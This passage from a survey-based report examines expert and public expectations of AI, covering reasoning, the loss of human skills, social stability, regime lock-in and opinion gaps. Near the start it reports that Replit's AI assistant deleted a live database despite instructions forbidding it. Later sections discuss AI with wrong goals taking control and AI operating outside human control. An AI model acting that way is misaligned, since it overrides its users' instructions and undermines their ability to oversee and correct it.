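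How reliable an AI needs to be also depends on whether anyone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. For systems that act on the outside world or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether the system can recover from a failure and whether people can keep it under control. Most failures by such agents are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. The coding company Replit's AI assistant, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A user who reads every draft can catch a wrong figure before it does damage, but reading the assistant's report afterwards would not have restored the database.

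## Do people expect better reasoning, in machines and in themselves?

Most AI researchers who answered a large survey in early 2025 doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, and many thought that human-level reasoning would require explicit logical rules as well as neural networks. Most experts on LEAP's panel think AI will make people better at solving problems, but the public is less sure. Experiments have found that people who get help from AI with a task tend to do worse once that help is gone.

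### What researchers believed in early 2025

Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, picked 24 experienced AI researchers to review 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and got 475 replies. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

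The panel describes reasoning as deriving new information from what a system already knows. Sound formal reasoning follows explicit rules that guarantee true conclusions if the starting assumptions are true, while plausible reasoning offers no such guarantee. For example, a rule-based program can prove that a chip design adds every pair of numbers correctly, but a language model can write a convincing argument that the design works and still be wrong. Researchers use the term "symbolic AI" for systems that work with explicit rules, in contrast to neural networks, which learn patterns from data.

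Survey respondents were asked to estimate the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or below.

This is weaker support for symbolic AI than it looks. Nobody gave a figure between 25% and 50%, so respondents probably chose from options 25 points apart. About 37% of them picked 50%, and people without a firm view often choose the middle of a scale. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Suppose a neural network writes proofs and a small rule-based program checks them. The network does nearly all the computation, but only the checker guarantees that the proofs are correct, so one researcher could call the system 5% symbolic and another 50%.

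Slightly more than 55% of respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% amounts to about 34% of everyone who took the survey. The Decoder, however, presents the result as the view of over 60% of researchers, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* similarly reports that most members wanted a large role for the older kind of AI. Of those who answered, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, and people who study reasoning may be more likely than their colleagues to think that AI needs special methods for it.

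Most of these respondents didn't think reasoning has to be infallible. When AAAI asked which properties a process needs to count as reasoning, 77.5% said it must be able to incorporate knowledge and 72.5% said it must be able to provide explanations. Only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness, and 23.7% required a formal system and solver. By these standards, a language model could count as reasoning. The panel thought the two lower figures reflected the recent focus on generative AI, and suggested that researchers do more to communicate the successes of formal methods. It also pointed out that formal systems already reason at clearly superhuman levels in some areas of science and engineering, so how hard it is to reach "human-level" reasoning depends on the task.

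Respondents agreed more about combining learning and reasoning than about how much of each to use. When asked how important it was to combine them, 76.9% answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

Some of the 76% of respondents who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI may not have been concerned about reasoning. The Decoder reports that the panel also saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events and interaction with the physical world. A researcher could also doubt current approaches without wanting symbolic AI, because they might expect a new kind of neural network to succeed where existing ones fail.

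The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. All of these answers date from 2025, and AI has since proved major open theorems. These proofs are strong evidence about mathematical reasoning, but weaker evidence about reasoning in subjects such as medicine or law, where no program can check an argument line by line.

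### Better with AI or better without it?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists whether they expected machines that reason well to leave people reasoning better or worse. This was part of a set of questions about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The institute asked separately about solving problems and making difficult decisions.

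*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger poll that can be used to check LEAP's public sample. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. The table shows how many respondents in each group expected AI to make people better at each skill.

| Group | Better at solving problems | Better at making difficult decisions |
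|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 72.7% | 58.3% |
| LEAP public, 2026 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Pew, US adults, 2025 | 29% | 19% |

LEAP's superforecasters were almost as hopeful as its experts about problem-solving, at 69.8%.

Pew's respondents were more pessimistic than LEAP's public. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and between 16% and 20% did so on each skill. Even excluding them, at most 36% expected people to become better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% in LEAP. LEAP's public group consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, reweighted to match the US population. People who enjoy answering long surveys about the future may well be more optimistic about thinking with AI. The surveys also took place ten months apart.

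In LEAP, 39% of the public expected people to get worse at making difficult decisions, about the same as the 40% in the Pew Research Center survey. But about 24% of LEAP's public expected no change or had no opinion, compared with about 41% of Pew's sample, so a larger share of LEAP's public expected improvement.

Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), which reports a survey by the polling company SSRS, also supports the more pessimistic view. American opinion on both skills was fairly balanced but leaned negative. Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

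Experts don't all share the optimism of LEAP's panel, either. *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports that the experts canvassed were worried about AI's effect on complex thinking and people's ability to act independently, though some were hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

People seem to worry more about other people's minds than about their own. In the 2025 Pew survey, 53% said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and 16% said it would improve it. But Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which more adults said chatbots help their own creativity than said chatbots hurt it, and the same was true of their knowledge. The difference arises partly because people who don't use chatbots could answer only the question about society. Users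 may also be right both that AI helps them and that it harms others, such as children still learning to write.

The surveys don't define "better at solving problems." Suppose someone solves seven out of ten problems today and, twenty years from now, solves nine with AI but only five without it. An optimist and a pessimist could agree on these facts, yet the optimist could say AI has made this person better at solving problems and the pessimist could say worse. Some of the gap between experts and the public could come from different readings of the question.

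At least for the experts, the answers also mostly concern AI less capable than AGI. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median LEAP expert expects it in 2050, about four years after the 20-year period ends.

### Tutor or substitute

The case for expecting AI to improve human reasoning treats it as a tutor:

1. Many people struggle with a subject because nobody has explained it in a way they can follow, or because they have nobody to ask.
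2. AI can explain things at any hour, adapt to what the learner already knows and never lose patience.
3. People who understand an explanation can apply it to the next problem.
4. People who learn with AI will therefore reason better, even when they work alone.

A student in India told Anthropic that their professor teaches 60 people and won't take many questions, but they could ask AI anything at two in the morning. Another interviewee, a lawyer in India, had developed a phobia of maths after doing badly at school, but had started learning trigonometry again and read 15 pages of *Hamlet* with AI's help.

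AI can also improve people's decisions by advising them, without teaching them anything. One American freelancer said that Claude had pieced together a medical history, which led to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. But people who rely on an adviser still have to recognise bad advice, which is hardest for those who know little about the subject.

The pessimistic argument is that AI will replace the practice that people need:

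1. People learn to reason by practising, which includes getting stuck and making mistakes.
2. AI can provide an answer with almost no effort from the user.
3. People usually take the easier route.
4. They will therefore practise less, and their skills will weaken or never develop.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, thinks AI tends to solve problems and make decisions for users instead of encouraging them to practise, and that people naturally turn to it for immediate solutions. He limits this claim to people who lack the motivation to use AI as a learning tool.

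Both sides can accept that a motivated learner benefits and that someone who copies answers doesn't. They mainly disagree about which kind of use will be more common. That probably depends on how companies design their products and what schools reward, as well as on human nature.

People may also disagree about whether the lost skills matter. Calculators made most people worse at long division, and few people mind, but long division is a narrow skill and a calculator's answers hardly ever need checking. Being able to follow an argument is useful almost everywhere, including for judging whether an AI's answer makes sense.

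Difficult decisions often depend on what the person values, so there may be no correct answer for a tutor to explain. A student in Japan told Anthropic's interviewer that Claude seemed to be deciding where to draw the line between itself and the student, and that even this remark didn't feel like the student's own opinion. Someone in that position might make wiser choices by most people's standards and still be worse at making decisions themselves. This may be one reason both experts and the public were less hopeful about decisions than about solving problems.

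### What users and teachers have seen

In Anthropic's interviews, 33% of people raised learning as a benefit and 17% raised cognitive atrophy, or loss of thinking skills, as a harm. About 30% of all interviewees had experienced or observed the learning benefits, but only about 8% had done so for atrophy. The other 9% who raised atrophy were worried about it but hadn't yet seen it.

This seems to favour the tutor argument, but people notice learning much more easily than they notice a skill fading. Someone who has become worse at structuring an essay may not find out until they have to write one without help. Feeling that you have learned something can also be misleading. One South Korean user got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers, and felt guilty because the grades didn't reflect real learning. If nobody had asked about concerns, this user might have looked successful.

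In the interviews, 24% of teachers reported seeing signs of atrophy, compared with 19% of academics and 16% of students. Teachers are better placed to notice a decline because they see what students can do without help. More than half of the students had also experienced learning benefits.

However, the teachers' figure doesn't show that atrophy is more common than students realise. Anthropic counted firsthand observation of other people as experience, and teachers observe a lot of people. If AI visibly harmed the thinking of only 2% of students, a teacher with 100 students would have an 87% chance of teaching at least one of them, while a student reporting only on their own thinking would have a 2% chance of being affected. The interviews don't include how many students each teacher had in mind, so we can't use the 24% to estimate the share of students whose thinking is getting worse.

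Tradespeople had the most favourable balance of learning to atrophy. About 45% had experienced learning benefits, second only to students, and just 4% had witnessed atrophy. The results were similar for self-employed researchers and people who weren't working. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and that students in formal education are more likely to use it as a shortcut. That is plausible, but tradespeople may also use AI less often than students do, or use it for subjects in which they had no skills to lose.

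### What experiments have found

Unlike interviews, randomised experiments can test whether AI use affects later performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people.

In the first experiment, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had access to GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with each problem and its solution. People in this group could type "answer?" to get the right answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, while the control group skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on results, so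 the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had given up.

This experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but members of the AI group could pass that test by copying. After this test and an attention check, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

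Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment, with 667 new participants. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and later took it away, so that both groups lost something from the screen. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

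The gap in correct answers had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6, which suggests that much of the first result came from the flaw. On a three-problem test, a six-point gap means about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people who had used AI. That is still a noticeable effect for a session of about 15 minutes. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, found the same general pattern.

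The way people used AI seemed to matter. Participants in the second experiment's AI group described their own use, with these results:

| Main use of AI | Share of AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers directly | 61% | 65% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group's 77%, as we would expect from the tutor argument. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored it (last row) solved 89% of the final problems, far more than the control group, although neither group had used AI. They were probably unusually able or motivated to begin with. Similarly, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the beginning, but such a short test could have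 missed differences that mattered on harder ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not show cause and effect.

The experiments don't show that AI destroyed people's existing skills, which would be surprising after 15 minutes. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves, so they were better practised. The AI group may also have put in less effort because they had got used to instant answers or were annoyed at losing them. A student with an exam to pass would have more reason to keep trying than someone paid a flat $3.40.

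Liu and colleagues cite two other experiments, both with students. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In a 2025 study by Barcaui, undergraduates who used AI for coursework also did worse, and the effect lasted. These studies are closer to real education than a paid session of fractions, and the harm was to learning that the students needed. They support the substitute argument when AI hands over answers. The evidence for the tutor argument is weaker, because a tutor that does less harm than a chatbot isn't necessarily better than ordinary practice.

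These results don't show whether LEAP's experts are wrong about the next 20 years. The experiments measured what people can do without AI, and an expert who expects AI to be available nearly all the time might care more about what people can do with it. In the second experiment, people who had used AI scored 71% without it, while those who hadn't used it scored 77%. If the first group could solve 95% of problems with AI's help, they would solve more problems overall than the second group as long as AI was available for more than a quarter of them. If years of dependence cut their unaided score to 40%, AI would have to be available for about two-thirds. This assumes that they can still tell when the AI is wrong, which gets harder as their own skills decline.

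## Do people expect a more stable society?

Experts mostly expect rapid AI progress to bring more cybercrime, a greater risk of catastrophe and possibly more dictatorships, though surveys have mainly asked them about threats. The arguments that AI could make society more stable come from essays, and even the optimistic ones describe what would have to go right rather than what will happen by default.

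### Why AI might reduce conflict

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three conditions that together could make cooperation more attractive than conflict:

- AI makes the world so rich that a bigger slice isn't worth the risk of fighting for it.
- AI agents make deals cheap. Many bargains that would help both sides never happen, because it costs too much to find partners, check facts, negotiate and enforce the result.
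- Defence is cheaper than attack, so groups that cooperate have less to fear from those that don't.

Whether abundance calms people depends on what they want. Suppose the world economy grows tenfold, and a ruler who controls half of it is thinking about seizing the rest. A ruler who values every extra dollar equally now has ten times as much to gain, while one who values each doubling of wealth equally has exactly as much to gain as before. Only a ruler who values each doubling less than the last has less reason to fight. Growth also can't create a second copy of a holy site that two groups claim, or make two countries both the most powerful. The post adds that there could be a final scramble for position before the abundance arrives.

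Enforceable agreements might do more than wealth to prevent war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, drawing on a classic paper by Fearon, explains that rational states may go to war because they can't trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and one will soon have a superweapon that lets it take 80. If they fight now, the war destroys 20 and each has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 55 to 45. But the other country knows that its rival could break the deal once the weapon is ready, leaving it with 20, so it attacks before then.

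Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, speculates that the countries could solve this problem by jointly building AI systems whose goals represent their compromise, then giving those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would work only if both sides could verify the systems' goals, and most researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues doubted that users in 2028 would know an AI's true reasons for a choice. It also doesn't help in the years before such systems exist, when the weaker country still has a reason to attack.

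Anecdotally, even people who like thinking about AGI find it hard to picture how it would make society more stable. In an informal online discussion of what AGI would be good for, one participant considered listing coordination as the only great thing people might be unable to achieve without AI, but left it out because they had no plausible story about how it would happen. Others doubted that the benefits they wanted required general AI. One thought fairly narrow AI could greatly improve everyone's social life, and another listed cures for cancer and malaria among the things AI might only speed up. The discussion had only a handful of commenters, so it doesn't show how common these views are.

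### Could AI favour democracy?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is much less confident about peace than about health. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will inherently favour democracy or peace, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. AI could also give dictators better propaganda and surveillance.

His hopes depend on democracies being ahead when powerful AI arrives. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and delay its rivals. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. If this worked, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

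Amodei thinks democracy might then spread within countries too. People with better education and mental health tend to support authoritarian leaders less. Dictators also depend on stopping opponents from realising how many others share their views. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI that dictators can't block and that organises resistance even better than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. Existing democracies could use AI to apply vague legal standards more consistently, help citizens find compromises and get people the public services they are entitled to. He admits these ideas "may be unrealistically utopian".

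The entente strategy has the same weakness as the deal between the two countries. A government that expects its rivals to gain lasting military superiority has a reason to act before that happens. A promise of shared benefits helps only if that government believes the coalition will keep sharing after it has won. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests. In January 2026, Amodei himself wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

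### How a regime could last for millions of years

A stable society isn't necessarily a good one, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make either kind last. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, which is close to the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their argument has three premises:

1. AI can preserve detailed goals for a very long time without losing any information.
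2. Institutions run by AI systems can keep pursuing those goals faithfully.
3. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power can stop anyone from disrupting it.

If all three hold, such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Writing preserves people's goals only roughly. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, but an AI that had spent a long time learning its creators' values could judge cases they never considered. Computers can also copy data almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance per year of getting a particular bit wrong. With 11 copies, the chance that most are wrong after a year is about one in 2.3 billion. If an institution corrected the copies every year, that bit would have about a 0.04% chance of changing in a million years. More copies would reduce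 the risk further, and keeping them in different places would protect them from local disasters.

It is harder to be sure that the AI would stay faithful. Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI exactly the goals its designers intend, and if nobody ever finds out, Finnveden and colleagues think AI with the wrong goals could end up ruling instead. Even a faithful system might change as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions, or let many copies with slightly different experiences vote. Voting wouldn't help if most copies drifted in the same direction, for example because the same argument persuaded them. The institution could even halt philosophy and technological progress to keep its AI from encountering ideas that might change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate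 internal drift almost completely, but they can't rule out every source of it.

Judging by history, a regime seems unlikely to avoid disruption; Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A future regime could face fewer threats, though. A world government would have no foreign invaders, AI systems needn't die and leave a succession crisis, and an army of loyal machines wouldn't join a coup. The end of ageing may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years.

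These methods would work for good or bad goals. The institution could ensure that people always make decisions democratically, or that everyone reveres a particular religion. Today a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and automation would remove that check. Automation could also protect a democratic constitution from a military coup. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to have institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But whoever sets up the institution would decide who gets to vote and what counts as reflection.

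The earlier essay *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* called its author's own treatment of such long-lasting societies "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, though it focuses on what is feasible and only briefly discusses what is likely. One reason to expect lock-in eventually is that a society has to enter a permanently stable state only once. If the chance were 0.1% each year, the probability of lock-in would be 63% within 1,000 years and 99% within 5,000 years. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

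### What forecasters expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast several threats to stability. The table shows the median expert's answers. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years.

| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
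| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecast risk of catastrophe under rapid progress is roughly five times higher for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which understates the change for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt.

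Forecast cybercrime losses for 2031 are about 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. But even if AI advances rapidly, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have in recent years. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The forecasts imply growth from 2025 to 2031 of about 22% a year in the rapid scenario and 14% in the slow one. At the recent pace, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Still, experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

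LEAP's "major harm event" is any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. A train crash caused by faulty AI could count, as could a cyberattack that killed nobody but did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event does happen, there is an even chance of it happening by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 31% by then. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A society could suffer several such events and remain stable, as it does after plane crashes.

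The forecasts about democracy relate more directly to political stability. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) will become authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four, and a 5% chance that the total will be at least five.

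These numbers don't show how much of the danger comes from AI. Someone could see a 20% chance of four or more authoritarian countries whatever happens with AI and still give two as their median forecast. To measure AI's contribution, we would also need at least the estimated chance of four or more under slow progress.

Democracy was also already in decline. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites data showing that the level of democracy the average person lived under in 2024 had fallen back to that of 1985. Autocracies have since outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in 20 years. Some of the 25% probably reflects trends like these.

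AI could still make repression easier. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information, some of them in democracies. The researchers looked at how these systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and obscure who is responsible. They deliberately chose systems from these three areas, so the study can show how AI helps repression but not how often it does.

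### Likely, terrible or both?

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the highest shares of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
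| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Concern reflects both how likely an outcome seems and how severe it would be. Researchers may have worried about deepfakes because deepfakes are already common, and about engineered viruses because a single one could kill millions. So they didn't necessarily think engineered viruses and authoritarian control were equally likely, even though the figures for the two match.

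*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks separately over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. With practical safety measures, only five stayed above 10%. Two of these were the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. False information, which topped the AI Impacts list, wasn't among those five, although the experts ranked it among the five most severe harms.

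This panel seems gloomier than LEAP's. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031 from all AI-driven causes combined, and even 50 deaths would count as major harm. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. That figure is too high because the real risks overlap. For example, a single cyberattack could count under several headings. The deaths and losses are also only examples of what counts as catastrophic, which may explain some of the difference.

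### What security and foreign policy specialists think

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people still serving in government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Respondents were also very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

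Over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they consider acceptable. That includes people who think the risk is exactly as high as they would tolerate, so this doesn't show that most find it unacceptable. Mauro also quotes Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development and 33% thought it would within two to three years. These figures add up to 103%, so they can't be separate answers to a single-choice question.

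The practitioners were also unsure whether the government could manage these risks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they worried that relying on AI companies for expertise leaves the government open to regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry they oversee. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample of the profession.

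Foreign policy experts doubt that several conditions for a more cooperative world will be met. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Only 5% expect domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI, and 68% expect AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors.

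They are split on how widely power will be shared. About 46% expect only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI, while 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Neither outcome is clearly more stable, because wider access makes it harder for one group to dominate but also gives more groups the means to attack.

More than 70% of the foreign policy experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for better governance. Governments may restrict individual products before such an accident happens. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

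Many specialists are pessimistic about world politics in general. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. It found that 63% expected the world to be worse off in ten years, and 40% foresaw another world war. Neither question assumed any particular progress in AI, so some of the pessimism in surveys about AI and stability may have little to do with AI.

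## Where do experts and the public disagree, and why?

AI experts are far more likely than the public to expect AI to be good for their country and for themselves. But the two groups expect several of the same harms, such as damage to privacy and relationships, and both want more say over AI's role in their lives. Only a few studies have asked both groups similar questions, and those studies chose their experts in very different ways.

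### The gap in the United States

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. Pew drew the adults from its randomly recruited panel and weighted their answers to match the population. To find experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, whose topics included business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, and invited those living in the US. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the makeup of the full population of AI experts, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

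| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| I'm more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |

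Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* reports two more gaps from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. For medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect. For the economy, 69% of experts and 21% of adults did. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* points out that Stanford's comparison relies on the same 2024 Pew survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

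Men were more optimistic than women in both groups, especially among experts. A positive effect on the country was expected by 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts who replied were men. If half had been women, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39, so the shortage of women explains some of the gap but not most of it.

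In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists a similar question about AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a positive impact, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. Compared with Pew's figures, these results make it look as if expert opinion hardly changed in under two years while the share of the public who were optimistic more than doubled.

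That is very unlikely. LEAP's public group is unusually engaged, and weighting by age or education can't correct for that. The group was also more hopeful than Pew's sample about problem-solving and difficult decisions. Other polls that repeated their questions found Americans growing more negative about AI during this period.

Answer options can also make a big difference to survey results. In Pew's survey, a third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them. If these people had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the share expecting a personal benefit would have risen from 24% to about 40%.

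LEAP's repeated question about AI's importance by 2040 is a better measure of change. The public's average rating on the Technological Richter Scale rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The scale measures importance rather than benefit, but this small rise doesn't suggest that the public's views were changing quickly.

### What 71 scenarios reveal

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, split the question into much smaller ones. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract says 1,110) and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, came out in April 2026, but Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates the data to early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

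Each person rated 15 statements, picked at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do or be in ten years. They used six-point scales to say how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

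On average, experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (+25 against +13), less risky (+19 against +35) and more useful (+15 against −5). Their overall feeling was close to neutral, at −4, while the public's was −20. Each gap is about half a step or less. The averages also depend on the list of scenarios, many of which were unpleasant, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the scores themselves.

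| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79 | +47 | +61 | +16 |
| increases the wealth of many people | +24 | −18 | +39 | −10 |
| creates many jobs | +16 | −31 | +44 | −5 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
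| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |

Experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they also leaned towards thinking it would create many, which the public doubted. Experts were neutral about job losses, perhaps because they assumed new jobs would follow.

We shouldn't read too much into any single row. With 119 experts rating 15 statements each, only about 25 experts rated any given scenario, so an expert score could easily be off by 20 points. Some of the public's answers also look rather careless. A score of −43 for the destruction of humanity is only about one step below neutral, which suggests that some people recorded a general feeling about AI without thinking much about the statement. Half of the public respondents finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, for about one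 euro. Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts' ratings varied more because their views are more nuanced, but careless answers would also pull the public's averages towards the middle.

### Do experts care less about risk?

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit influenced people's overall feelings about AI. Benefit mattered about three times as much as risk to experts, and about twice as much to the public. Their regressions, on the scale from −100 to +100, were roughly:

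- **Experts:** value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- **Public:** value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

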